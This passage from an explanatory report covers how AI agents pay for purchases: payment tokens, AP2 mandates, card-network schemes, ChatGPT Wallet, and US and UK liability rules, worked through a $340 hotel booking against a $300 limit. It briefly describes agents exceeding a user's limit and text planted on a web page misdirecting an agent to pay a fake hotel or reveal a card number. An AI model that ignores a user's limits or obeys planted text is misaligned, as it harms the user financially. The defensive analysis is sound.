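4. Has each queued job, scheduled action and message finished, expired or met with a refusal? A reply that only acknowledges the cancellation request doesn't count.
5. Is there a record of everything that services accepted before they began refusing the agent?
6. Does any agent still at work have separate, current authority to continue?

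A definite "no" means the revocation is incomplete. If nobody can answer one of the questions, its status is unknown. Ana can't answer most of them herself, so the agent provider and the services would have to supply the evidence.

Suppose a user disconnects her booking and search agents from a travel site at 2 p.m. The booking agent has a 60-minute token issued at 1:50, and the search agent has one issued at 1:58. If the site accepts tokens until they expire, the last one stops working at 2:58, provided that neither agent can renew. If the authorization server cancels both tokens immediately, and the site checks tokens with that server (introspection) but reuses each answer for up to 60 seconds, both should fail by 2:01. But if the site sent the hotel a booking request at 1:59 and still has no reply at 3 p.m., someone has to ask the hotel whether it accepted the request.

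## Letting an agent pay

Ana's access token lets her agent book a room at the travel site, but it doesn't move money. If the agent pays with her real card number, anyone who obtains the number from the agent or the site may be able to use it elsewhere. Payment companies therefore offer agents a substitute that works only for a particular purchase. Some newer systems add a mandate, a signed record of what Ana allowed the agent to buy or spend, so that another company can refuse a payment over her limit.

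### A substitute for the card number

A payment token stands in for a card number, and the company that issued it can match it to the real card. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe introduced one for agents in 2025 as part of their Agentic Commerce Protocol. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* sets out the steps:

1. The user saves a card in ChatGPT and checks out.
2. OpenAI sends the card details and a set of limits to the merchant's payment company.
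3. That company returns a payment token.
4. OpenAI passes the token to the merchant, which uses it to collect the payment.

Stripe's version is the Shared Payment Token. For Ana's booking, the limits might look like this, with the amount in cents:

```json
{
  "allowance": {
    "reason": "one_time",
    "max_amount": 34000,
    "currency": "usd",
    "merchant_id": "travel-site",
    "checkout_session_id": "ana-room-5512",
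    "expires_at": "2026-12-05T14:15:00Z"
  }
}
```

If the payment company enforces these limits, a thief who copies the token can't spend it at another shop, and the travel site can't use it for a second booking. The merchant and its payment company remain responsible for refunds and chargebacks.

But in the specification's example, "max_amount" is the checkout total, not Ana's budget, so the token for a $340 booking would allow $340. This stops the travel site from adding another $20 later, but the agent can still choose a room that is $40 over her budget.

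### The five roles in AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) can add a check against the user's own limit. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in without passwords. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among five roles:

| Role | In Ana's booking | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | The booking agent | Finds a room and drafts the mandates |
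| Trusted surface | A confirmation screen on her phone | Shows Ana the mandates and obtains her consent |
| Credential provider | Her digital wallet | Checks the payment mandate and releases a payment token |
| Merchant | The travel site | Signs its offer and checks the checkout mandate |
| Merchant payment processor | The company that handles the site's card payments | Checks that the payment token belongs to this booking |

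AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model as a potential attacker. The trusted surface must not use a language model, and every party must run its checks in conventional code.

The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and it goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and with which card. According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the credential provider, the card network and the merchant's payment processor verify this mandate. Either mandate can be closed, describing one exact purchase, or open, setting limits for a purchase the agent has yet to choose.

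### Signing with the user present

If Ana is available to approve the booking, she sees the final price and the agent needs only closed mandates:

1. The agent chooses a room, and the travel site signs a checkout, which states the room, the price and the terms.
2. The agent drafts a checkout mandate and a payment mandate. Both contain a hash of the signed checkout, so nobody can attach them to a different booking.
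3. The trusted surface shows Ana the details, and she approves them, for example with a fingerprint.
4. The trusted surface signs both mandates with Ana's key and returns them to the agent.
5. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and releases a payment token.
6. The agent sends the payment token and the checkout mandate to the travel site. The site compares the mandate with its own offer and starts the payment.
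7. The payment processor checks the payment mandate. The processor and the site then issue signed receipts.

### Signing with the user absent

If Ana wants the agent to book while she is on a flight, she has to sign her limits before she leaves:

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate, which contain her limits and the agent's public key.
2. Ana approves them on the trusted surface, which signs them with her key.
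3. Later, the agent chooses a room and obtains a signed checkout from the travel site.
4. The agent drafts the closed mandates and signs them with its own key.
5. The credential provider receives both payment mandates. It releases a payment token only if the closed one meets the limits in the open one.
6. The travel site receives the payment token and both checkout mandates, and makes the same comparison for the room.
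7. The payment and the receipts follow as before.

The site can also refuse to proceed without Ana and ask for her direct approval.

The key that signs Ana's mandates may not be her own. AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes how an outside issuer, such as a bank, can give the user a credential for signing mandates. AP2 also allows the agent provider to sign with its own key once the user has consented on the provider's screen. This is easier for consumers, but the signature then shows only that the provider claims Ana consented, which would be weak evidence in a dispute with her.

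### Mandates for the hotel booking

Suppose Ana signs her limits and leaves. Her open checkout mandate might look like this, with labels in place of the real keys and hashes:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.checkout.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    {
      "type": "checkout.allowed_merchants",
      "allowed": [{ "id": "travel-site", "name": "Travel Site" }]
    },
    {
      "type": "checkout.line_items",
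      "items": [{
        "id": "room",
        "acceptable_items": [
          { "id": "hotel-a-11dec", "title": "Hotel A, 11 December" },
          { "id": "hotel-b-11dec", "title": "Hotel B, 11 December" }
        ],
        "quantity": 1
      }]
    }
  ],
  "cnf": "public-key-of-booking-agent-07",
  "exp": 1796515200
}
```

Her open payment mandate contains the $300 limit, again in cents:

```json
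{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "USD", "max": 30000 },
    {
      "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [{ "id": "travel-site", "name": "Travel Site" }]
    },
    {
      "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "hash-of-open-checkout-mandate"
    }
  ],
  "cnf": "public-key-of-booking-agent-07",
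  "exp": 1796515200
}
```

Both mandates expire at the end of 5 December 2026, UTC. Like key-bound tokens, they are useless to a thief who lacks the booking agent's private key.

The agent then chooses Hotel A, and a tax on the last page raises the price to $340. The travel site signs a checkout for that amount. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate, which contains the site's signed checkout and its hash, and this closed payment mandate:

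```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.1",
  "transaction_id": "hash-of-signed-checkout",
  "payee": { "id": "travel-site", "name": "Travel Site" },
  "payment_amount": { "amount": 34000, "currency": "USD" },
  "payment_instrument": { "id": "ana-debit-card", "type": "card" }
}
```

The credential provider should refuse this payment because 34,000 is more than 30,000. It must send the agent a receipt containing an error, and it releases no payment token. The agent may then use the same open mandates to try Hotel B. If the credential provider failed to catch the excess amount, the card network or the site's payment processor might still catch it.

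The travel site's own check would not stop the booking, because AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines constraints for the merchant and items but none for the price, and Hotel A is on Ana's list.

The outcome changes if Ana is present or the limit is missing:

| Situation | Is the $340 booking refused? | By whom? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana is absent and signed a $300 limit | Yes | The credential provider |
| Ana is absent and her payment mandate has no amount limit | No | – |
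| Ana is present and notices the price | Yes | Ana |
| Ana is present and approves without noticing | No | – |
| Ana is absent, the site charges $300 and the hotel collects $40 at the desk | No | – |

Ana's presence can therefore make a costly mistake more likely. With closed mandates alone, no company has her $300 limit to check the price against, so she has to notice for herself if the price is too high. An app could avoid this by applying her limit even when she is there to approve the booking.

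### Gaps in the limits

To list acceptable rooms, the agent has to find them before Ana leaves. If a better room appears an hour later, its identifier won't be on the list, so the agent can't book it. Ana could leave out the list, but her mandates would then allow anything the travel site sells for up to $300, including a rental car.

AP2 also has no standard constraint for refund terms. Developers can define one, but a travel site that doesn't recognise it must treat the check as failed. The site can then ask Ana to approve the booking directly. This will interrupt her more often, but it is safer than silently dropping the condition.

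Because the amount limit applies to each payment separately, AP2 also forbids the agent from presenting an open mandate again until it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt was rejected. Conventional software on the agent's side has to enforce this rule. Credential providers, card networks and payment processors may reject overlapping mandates, but they don't have to.

For repeated purchases, AP2 has a separate budget constraint, which caps the total of all payments. The credential provider can enforce it only by keeping a running total.

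The documentation is inconsistent about units. It defines the amount limit as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples has a maximum of 100.50. The example budget is 1000.00, with no mention of cents. A developer who confused dollars and cents could turn Ana's $300 limit into $3 or $30,000.

AP2 hides some information from the travel site. The agent can show the site the entry for Hotel A without revealing that Hotel B was also acceptable, and the $300 limit is in the payment mandate, which is meant for other companies. But UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which explains how to use AP2 with the Universal Commerce Protocol for online shopping, puts that mandate inside the payment details the merchant receives. A site that processes its own payments could therefore probably read Ana's limit.

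One company may also hold several or all of the roles. If Ana's agent provider also supplies the trusted surface and acts as credential provider, the company whose agent made the mistake is the first to check for it. For a limit that matters, it seems better for her bank or another separate company to be the credential provider.

### Visa, Mastercard and EMVCo

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps a merchant check that a request comes from the agent it names. *Protocol Deep Dive*, a comparison of payment protocols, dates the protocol's launch to 14 October 2025 and describes it as a way of signing web requests. The signature would help the travel site tell Ana's agent from an impostor, but it would not show that she had allowed the agent to spend $340. Visa also offers a pilot service, documented in its *Intelligent Commerce*, that uses a passkey to bind a payment token to a cardholder's device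 or browser.

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google, is closer to AP2. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes a record that links the cardholder's identity, the instructions and the resulting purchase. According to a third-party summary by Legal Context Protocol, the card's issuer signs a credential that ties the consumer to the card and lasts about a year, and the consumer then signs the limits for the agent. The issuer's signature gives a merchant better evidence that the real cardholder set the limits than an agent provider's signature alone would.

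Mastercard plans to build Verifiable Intent into Agent Pay, its system for purchases by agents. Agent Pay also registers agents and issues payment tokens for them. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* is still a draft specification, version 0.1. Its limits are much like AP2's and cover merchants, items, amounts and budgets. One criticism, made in a May 2026 draft submitted to the IETF, is that such limits don't tie a purchase to conditions at the moment it happens. For example, Ana's mandate would still be valid even if her meeting had been cancelled that morning.

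Budgets are harder to enforce when several companies handle the payments. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a consumer who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. The first purchase, for $70, and the next two are within the limit, but a fourth could exceed it even though the merchant has done nothing wrong and the payment token is still valid. If the agent used two cards from different banks, each bank would see only part of the spending.

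To address this, EMVCo (2026), which manages technical specifications for card payments, proposed a draft framework on 1 September. It introduces "Intent Services", a shared layer in which companies could register a consumer's instructions and look them up before, during and after a payment. This resembles the shared ledger that prevents several agents from spending the same budget. Clinton Allen, who chairs EMVCo's task force on agentic payments, says in an EMVCo interview that the services would complement signed records such as Verifiable Intent. EMVCo may later add ways to identify the agent and to mark a payment as made by an agent.

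The systems solve different parts of the problem, and a single purchase could involve several of them:

| System | What it adds | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Shared payment token | A payment token for one purchase | Published specification |
| AP2 | Signed limits on the purchase and the payment | Version 0.2 |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Proof of which agent sent a request | Launched in October 2025 |
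| Verifiable Intent | An issuer's proof of the cardholder's identity, linked to signed limits | Draft, version 0.1 |
| EMVCo's framework | A shared record of instructions across several payments | Draft; public comments closed on 30 September 2026 |

A signed amount limit provides most of the control Ana needs for her single booking. EMVCo's shared record would matter more if she gave her agent a monthly travel budget.

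### ChatGPT Wallet at launch

OpenAI announced its current payment system on 13 November in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Its earlier system, Instant Checkout, let people buy within ChatGPT. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) noted in June that the service had struggled, and OpenAI shelved it. In November, the payment processor Worldpay still documented the older system's token in *Pay via AI Agent (Delegate token)*.

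Wallet requires the user to approve every purchase. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, describes the process:

1. The user adds a card once.
2. When the agent has prepared a purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card.
3. The user approves with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check, which creates a record of what the agent may buy.
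4. The card network issues a payment token with its own card number, security code and expiry date.
5. The agent pays with the payment token, and the charge goes to the real card.

Neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real card details. The user keeps the card's rewards and its protections for eligible disputes, such as those over defective items. At launch, Wallet is available only to adults in the United States who subscribe to ChatGPT Pro and have an eligible US card. It works through "dots", OpenAI's agents, and supports American Express, Mastercard and Visa.

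If Ana used Wallet to book her hotel, she would see the $340 total and could refuse it. Even if she approved it, the booking might not go through. The payment tokens work with existing checkouts, but merchants' fraud systems may decline a legitimate purchase because an agent made it (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*).

The limits that OpenAI plans to add could also cover categories of purchase or time periods. In the opinion article *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) calls a system that needs approval for every purchase "a faster checkout button, not an agent". This seems too harsh for a hotel booking, where the search takes most of the time and approving the purchase with a fingerprint takes a second. The criticism is stronger for frequent small purchases, or for a concert ticket that may sell out while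 the user is asleep.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*, Visa's Forestell predicts that once a user has approved a thousand purchases, the agent will offer to stop asking for approval.

### What a valid mandate proves

Suppose the agent booked a room for $280 while Ana was absent, and every check passed. The signatures would show that the travel site offered that room at that price, that someone with an accepted key signed the $300 limit, and that the purchase was approved with the booking agent's key. The checks would show that the purchase was within the limits. These records can serve as evidence in a dispute, but they don't show that Ana understood the confirmation screen or that the room was the one she meant.

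Wagman gives the example of an agent booking a family holiday on a $5,000 budget. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that removes the checked bags. Every payment is authorised and every merchant delivers what the agent ordered, but the family doesn't get the holiday it asked for.

The same thing could happen to Ana if her agent misread the calendar and listed rooms for 12 December instead of 11. If she approved the list without noticing, the mandates would contain the wrong date, and the credential provider and the travel site would have no reason to object.

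Wagman wants mandates to record the user's priorities, the compromises they accept and when the agent must ask. One of her examples is "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". A program could check this if the travel site stated its refund terms in a standard field. Signing a vaguer preference, such as for a quiet hotel, would not make the agent's judgement more reliable.

AP2's designers accept that an agent may choose badly, and they rely on the limits to contain the damage. If Ana's limit is correct and the agent can use the mandate only once, it can charge her card at most $300, even if it books a room for the wrong night.

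## Who bears the loss from a disputed payment

Suppose the $340 for the booking has left Ana's account and the hotel refuses a refund. Ana could tell the travel site that the booking doesn't bind her, ask her bank to return the payment, or demand compensation from her agent provider. Each claim depends on different rules, and winning one doesn't settle the others. If the bank returned the $340 but the contract was valid, the hotel could still demand the price from her.

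### Whether the booking binds Ana

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, suggests this rule may help companies enforce purchases in which no consumer took part. The Act also attributes an electronic order to a person if it was that person's act, and under the official commentary, a person's acts include those of their software.

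Ana's $300 limit therefore gives her little protection against the travel site, whether a court treats the agent as her tool or applies the rules on apparent authority. She would have a better case if the site had been told about the limit or had some other reason to doubt the order.

Under the Act, an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's program can cancel the mistake's effect if the program gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. For example, a shopper might type 11 instead of 1 on a site that accepts orders without a confirmation page. The shopper must promptly report the mistake, follow reasonable instructions about returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. A company can't remove this right through its terms.

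This rule fits Ana's case badly because it covers errors the individual makes, and Ana stated her limit correctly. She could argue that the agent's mistakes should count as hers if its acts do. The site's operator would reply that the last page showed the full $340 before the agent confirmed. The Act doesn't settle whether a page that only software reads gives an individual a chance to correct an error. Ana's argument would be stronger if the agent had booked through a programming interface with no confirmation step.

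New York is the only state that has not adopted the Act. The federal E-SIGN Act also recognises contracts that programs make, if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind, but E-SIGN has no equivalent rule on errors.

### Debit cards and Regulation E

Regulation E implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the regulation with an official commentary. According to CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised if it meets three conditions:

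- A person other than the consumer initiated it.
- That person had no actual authority to do so.
- The consumer received no benefit from it.

If a consumer gives someone an "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of access to the account, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank that they may no longer make them. Under the official comment, the consumer is "fully liable" even if that person, such as a family member or co-worker, exceeds the authority given. If Ana lent her brother her debit card to spend up to $300 and he spent $340, the bank would not owe her even the extra $40.

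Telling the bank protects her only against later transfers. If she notified the bank at 2:05 p.m. and her brother spent another $280 at 2:30, she would not have to pay the $280, but she would still lose the $340. Disconnecting an agent in an app does not notify the bank. Benton (2025) explains in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* that a third party can report an unauthorised transfer on a consumer's behalf, though the bank may ask for proof that the third party is acting for the consumer. An agent provider could therefore offer to notify the bank whenever a user disconnects an agent, but the exclusion itself mentions only notice from the consumer.

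When a transfer is unauthorised, the consumer's share depends on how quickly she reports the problem:

| When the consumer reports a lost or stolen access device | The most she can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of the loss or theft | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days after the bank sends the first statement showing an unauthorised transfer | $500 |
| After those 60 days | Up to $500 for transfers within the 60 days, and no limit for later ones |

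Beyond the first $50, a consumer who gives late notice is liable only for later transfers that the bank can prove prompt notice would have prevented, up to a total of $500. In one of Benton's examples, a consumer learns on Monday that her card is gone. The thief takes $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday, and she tells the bank on Friday. She loses $50 of the $600 and all of the $100, for a total of $150. If the thief had taken $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, she would lose the $500 maximum.

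If no access device was involved, the consumer loses nothing on transfers within the 60 days. The bank can't charge her more because she was careless, for example by writing her PIN on the card, and it can't raise these limits in its contract. It also has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised.

Under the regulation's third condition, a transfer is not unauthorised if the consumer benefits from it. If Ana sleeps in the $340 room, her claim against the bank becomes much weaker. The Consumer Bankers Association's paper reverses this condition. It suggests that receiving a benefit restores the consumer's protection after someone exceeds their authority.

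### Whether software counts as a person

Regulation E defines a person as a natural person or an organisation, which excludes AI agents, so it doesn't specify who initiates a transfer when an agent pays. Chargeflow found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026.

One reading is that the agent is Ana's tool and she initiated the transfer herself, so it was not unauthorised. Another is that the agent provider initiated it. The provider counts as a person because it is an organisation, and Ana gave it access to her account, so the comment about family members would apply. She bears the full $340 on both readings.

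Ana would have a stronger case if she could show that the provider acted without authority and that she never gave it an access device. A payment token might help her show the second point, because the regulation defines an access device as something the consumer can use to initiate transfers, and a token issued to an agent may be usable only by the agent. The bank would answer that Ana supplied her card when she set up the agent's wallet. Her reading also seems hard to reconcile with the comment's purpose, since she chose to let the agent spend.

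The Consumer Bankers Association treats the question of who bears the loss as a core uncertainty. The law firm Goodwin argues in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* that disputes between users and banks are largely settled, because a user who gives credentials to a human or an AI is responsible for what follows. Goodwin's view seems better for an agent that merely exceeds its limit, because the two most natural readings lead to the same result. The uncertainty matters more when an attacker has influenced the agent.

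### Credit cards and Regulation Z

Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, limits a credit cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50 or the amount charged before she notified the card issuer, whichever is less. But a charge is unauthorised only if the person who made it had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit.

Apparent authority makes the test harder for Ana to meet. The travel site saw a valid token and no spending limit, so it could reasonably believe that the agent was allowed to spend $340. If the site had received a signed payment mandate showing the $300 limit, that belief would be hard to defend. Whether the charge was authorised could therefore depend on whether the site received the limit.

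Regulation Z doesn't settle the status of software either. Apparent authority belongs to someone who acts for another person, so a tool can't have it. If the agent is only a tool, the charge may be Ana's own. The Consumer Bankers Association calls it "at best, unclear" whether letting an AI agent buy things gives it the kind of authority the regulation describes.

The paper also cites a Connecticut case on the benefit condition, *Citibank v. Gifesman* (2001). A cardholder received $25 a month for letting someone else become a secondary user of his account. He couldn't claim unauthorised use, even if a third person had made the charges, because he had benefited from the arrangement.

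Credit cards give Ana another ground for a dispute. As Goodwin explains, a consumer can challenge a charge for goods or services that she did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. She must do so within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. If she succeeds, the merchant usually bears the loss. This ground would help Ana if the hotel had no room for her, but it is weak if the hotel kept the room ready and she didn't want it.

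### Ana's share of the $340

The table below shows Ana's likely loss under the two regulations for one payment of $340, assuming a prompt report and no use of the room. In the last case, her limit is $400 instead of $300.

| What happened | Debit card | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| A thief stole a token and booked a room for himself | $0 to $50 | $0 to $50 |
| Text on a web page led the agent to pay a fake hotel | Probably $340 | Probably $0, because there was no room |
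| The agent ignored her $300 limit | $340 | Probably $340 |
| The agent kept within her $400 limit but chose a room an hour from her meeting | $340 | $340, unless she can show that she did not accept the room |

**Stolen token.** Ana did not give the thief access, so the payment is unauthorised. On a debit card, she loses up to $50 if the token counts as a stolen access device and nothing if it doesn't. The major card networks also promise cardholders zero liability for unauthorised payments, usually with exceptions. Benton notes that the bank has to honour this promise if its account agreement includes it.

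Even without such a promise, a late report could cost Ana money. If she learned of the theft on Monday but told nobody, and the thief booked the room on Thursday, she could lose the full $340 on a debit card, but the bank would have to prove that notice by the end of Wednesday would have prevented the payment. On a credit card, she would still lose at most $50.

**Misdirected agent.** Who bears the loss depends on who makes the payment. If a web page tricks the agent into revealing Ana's card number and the attacker then charges the card, the payment is probably unauthorised, because the official comment on Regulation E counts payments made by a person who obtained an access device from the consumer by fraud. Her loss would then be at most $50.

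If the agent pays the attacker's fake hotel directly, the attacker has not initiated the transfer, so Ana probably bears the $340 loss under Regulation E. The commentary protects a consumer who is forced to withdraw money at a cash machine, but it has no similar rule for a deceived agent. Such different results are hard to justify when the same attacker uses the same page to take the same amount.

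If she paid by credit card, she can dispute the charge because the hotel never supplied a room. She could also argue that the attacker, who planted the text that misled the agent, can't have believed the agent had authority. If she paid by debit card, she might recover the money through the card network's own procedures for goods and services that never arrive. These arguments would be much weaker if the hotel were real and had a room for her.

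When an agent spends $40 over its user's limit on a travel site, Regulation E's official comment on exceeded authority makes the user liable for the whole payment, including the $40. If she paid by credit card instead, her best argument is that the site knew about the limit.

Ana has no claim under Regulation E for the unwanted room because the agent had actual authority to spend $340. Goodwin gives the harder example of an agent that books a flight meeting every stated requirement but allows only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags between flights. The passenger could argue that a usable ticket was an unspoken condition. That argument is plausible for an impossible connection but much less so for a hotel an hour from a meeting.

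Other payment methods may offer less protection. For business payment orders and wire transfers, state law generally makes the customer liable for an unauthorised order if the bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. Cryptocurrency payments may fall outside Regulation E. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that an agent looking for low fees might choose a less protected method. Ana could then lose the $50 limit on her liability to save a few cents in fees.

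### Visa's rules for agent platforms

Visa released its first rules for agent purchases on 18 April 2026, according to Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026), in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*. The edition of 24 October 2026 contains them in section 4.1.23, "Agentic Platform Requirements". Chargeflow summarises the main parts:

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| 4.1.23.3 | The provider must obtain the cardholder's consent and verify her identity before it stores a card or acts on payment instructions, and the instructions must have an expiry date |
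| 4.1.23.4 | The agent may use only criteria that the cardholder defined |
| 4.1.23.8 | An order confirmation must remain available for at least 120 days |
| 4.1.23.10 | The cardholder is responsible for any actions that the provider takes |
| 4.1.23.11 | Visa may disqualify a provider |

If Ana's agent ignored her $300 limit, its provider would apparently break the rule on criteria, but Ana would still be responsible for the payment. Visa could disqualify the provider, which might protect other customers but wouldn't return her money.

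The responsibility rule can't override federal law. Visa says its rules govern the participation of its financial-institution clients, and Ana is not one of them. Her bank could include the same rule in her card agreement, but a contract can't increase a consumer's liability for unauthorised debit payments. The $50 limit would still apply if a thief stole her token and she reported it promptly.

The rule is likely to matter most where federal law is unclear, for example when a web page misdirects the agent. Chargeflow suggests merchants cite the rule when a cardholder says the agent acted alone. Visa has not created a separate procedure for these disputes. A cardholder who denies an online purchase still uses the existing category, as TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this* points out.

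Mastercard's published rules for agent payments require clear intent, secure credentials and a verifiable agent, but they don't assign liability. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* describes the division of losses among merchants, card issuers and agent platforms as largely unresolved once a dispute goes beyond simple fraud.

In April 2026, American Express promised to cover some of these losses through Agent Purchase Protection, which would protect eligible customers from charges caused by an AI agent's error. According to the company's *The next generation of commerce*, the agent must be registered and send American Express the customer's authenticated purchase intent. The protection could cover Ana's $340 booking if the intent included her $300 limit.

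Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, a consumer guide from November 2026, lists American Express as the only card provider that currently offers protection against incorrect AI purchases. But the company's announcement says the protection will apply "in the future", so a customer should confirm that it has started before relying on it.

### The UK's consent rule

Under regulation 67 of the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised if the payer consented to it in the way she and her payment provider had agreed. Someone else may start the payment for her, so the agent does not need to be the legal payer.

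If Ana had a UK bank, the result could depend on what she and the bank had agreed would count as her consent. If the bank accepted signed mandates as consent, her $300 mandate would be good evidence that she had not consented to $340. But if she had agreed that any payment from the connected agent counted as hers, the bank could argue that the $340 was authorised.

UK payment providers usually bear the loss from unauthorised payments unless the payer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence, Chargeflow reports. The UK rule could be better for Ana than America's Regulation E, which makes her fully liable when someone she trusted with her card exceeds their authority. She would still have to show that she had consented to no more than $300.

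The government is considering changes, and on 14 July 2026 HM Treasury published its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026). *HM Treasury consults on a future proof framework for payments* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that the Treasury asked whether the existing rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised transactions remain suitable for payments by agents. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, quotes the Treasury's view that the present regulations "may not fully facilitate the use of agentic AI".

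That wording suggests the Treasury wants to make agent payments easier as well as safer. If it let a user approve many future payments at once, it would also need to decide what happens when one of them exceeds the user's instructions. The consultation closed on 6 October, and the Treasury had not published a response by 16 November.

### Who wants whom to pay

Banks generally don't want to cover losses caused by an agent's poor judgement. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that consumers may have to pay for their agents' mistakes, but it prefers private network rules, covering developers and merchants as well as banks, to immediate legislation. Its announcement, *CBA Releases White Paper Examining Agentic AI, Consumer Payments* (Loyd), stresses that the paper doesn't call for immediate new regulation.

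Banks can reasonably argue that they should not bear the loss when nobody has told them the user's limit. That argument fails if the bank received the limit in a form its software could check and approved the payment anyway.

Agent providers also put the responsibility on users. OpenAI updated its *Service terms* (2026) on the day it announced ChatGPT Wallet. The terms make users responsible for transactions that OpenAI's agents carry out for them, and require users to give suitable guidance, monitor their accounts and promptly raise errors with the bank or payment provider. If Ana raised an error with her bank, the bank could still reply that she had authorised the agent.

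OpenAI's position is easier to defend for Wallet, where the user sees the total and approves every purchase, than for an agent that acts alone. Ana can set a clear limit for such an agent, but she can't enforce it. The provider chooses and tests the model, and the provider's software can compare the price with the limit before paying.

Consumer groups, including the National Consumer Law Center and the Consumer Federation of America, took part in the discussions behind the Consumer Bankers Association's paper, but the paper doesn't attribute opinions to them. One participant proposed that states license AI providers and require them to post surety bonds, which could cover customers' losses. Another suggested a right to challenge an agent's decision, modelled on the process for correcting a credit report.

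The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy group, asked the CFPB in March 2026 to ensure that people who use approved agents keep their right to have payment errors corrected. This would help consumers because they could claim from a bank they already deal with. But the bank could not have prevented many of these errors, and it might block agent payments if it has no way to recover the money from the agent provider.

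A New York enforcement attorney argued in November that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The attorney was speaking at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a banking organisation. This opinion does not change the present rules. It is strongest for a case like Ana's, where the instruction was clear and easy to check.

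New federal legislation on this point does not seem close. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that this was not the time for new laws on AI agents, though he warned companies against using agents to avoid blame. In June, Representative Bill Foster had asked whether the law was ready for payments that go wrong because of an agent (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *Bank Policy Institute*, 2026).

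### Who could have prevented the loss

Wagman proposes deciding in advance who pays, for example by asking which party can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Suppose one booking in 1,000 exceeds its limit by $40. The average loss is 4 cents per booking, so a check that prevents these errors is worthwhile if it costs less than that. Software can compare each price with the limit for far less than 4 cents, while asking Ana to watch every booking would take up much of the time the agent was meant to save.

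The party best placed to prevent the loss differs between the four cases:

| What happened | Who could most easily have prevented it | Who probably bears most of it on a debit card |
|---|---|---|
| A thief stole a token | The company that stored the token, or the bank if the payment looked suspicious | The bank or the merchant |
| A web page misdirected the agent | The agent provider, or the site that displayed the planted text | Ana |
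| The agent ignored a clear limit | The agent provider, or another company that received the limit | Ana |
| The agent bought something unwanted within the limit | Ana if her instruction was vague, or the provider if the agent misread a clear one | Ana |

The present rules deal fairly well with theft but poorly with cases where the agent ignores a clear limit set by the user. Ana pays the full $340, although a simple check by her provider would have stopped the payment. Making the provider pay would give it a direct reason to run that check. The case for this is weaker when she says only "find me somewhere nice", because the provider would then be covering the loss whenever she disliked the agent's choice.

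Card companies have used liability to encourage better security. When they introduced chip cards, they made the party that had not adopted the technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. Wagman cites this as a precedent for agents. A similar rule could charge the loss to any company that received a signed limit and approved a payment above it. If the agent provider never passed the limit on, it would bear the loss.

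Such a rule would need to address agents that people run themselves, since there may be no provider to charge. It would also give providers a reason to ask users for approval more often. Goodwin notes that making users review the terms before each purchase would reduce the risk but make the product less attractive.

For now, a claim against the provider depends on the contract and on general principles of law. Goodwin expects courts to look at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Many online services require arbitration and restrict group lawsuits, so small claims may never reach a court, and few people would spend several days in arbitration to recover $40.

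Kiplinger recommends that users set up a separate bank account with a small balance for the agent. If Ana had kept $300 in such an account and turned off overdrafts, the bank would probably have declined the $340 payment without needing to know her instructions. A credit card would give her more grounds to dispute a purchase, but its credit limit would probably be too high to stop this one.

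## Proving what the user authorised

Ana says she set a $300 limit, but a bank or court has to decide whether to believe her. Her agent provider holds the best record of that instruction, and it is also the company she might sue.

### An unwanted shirt

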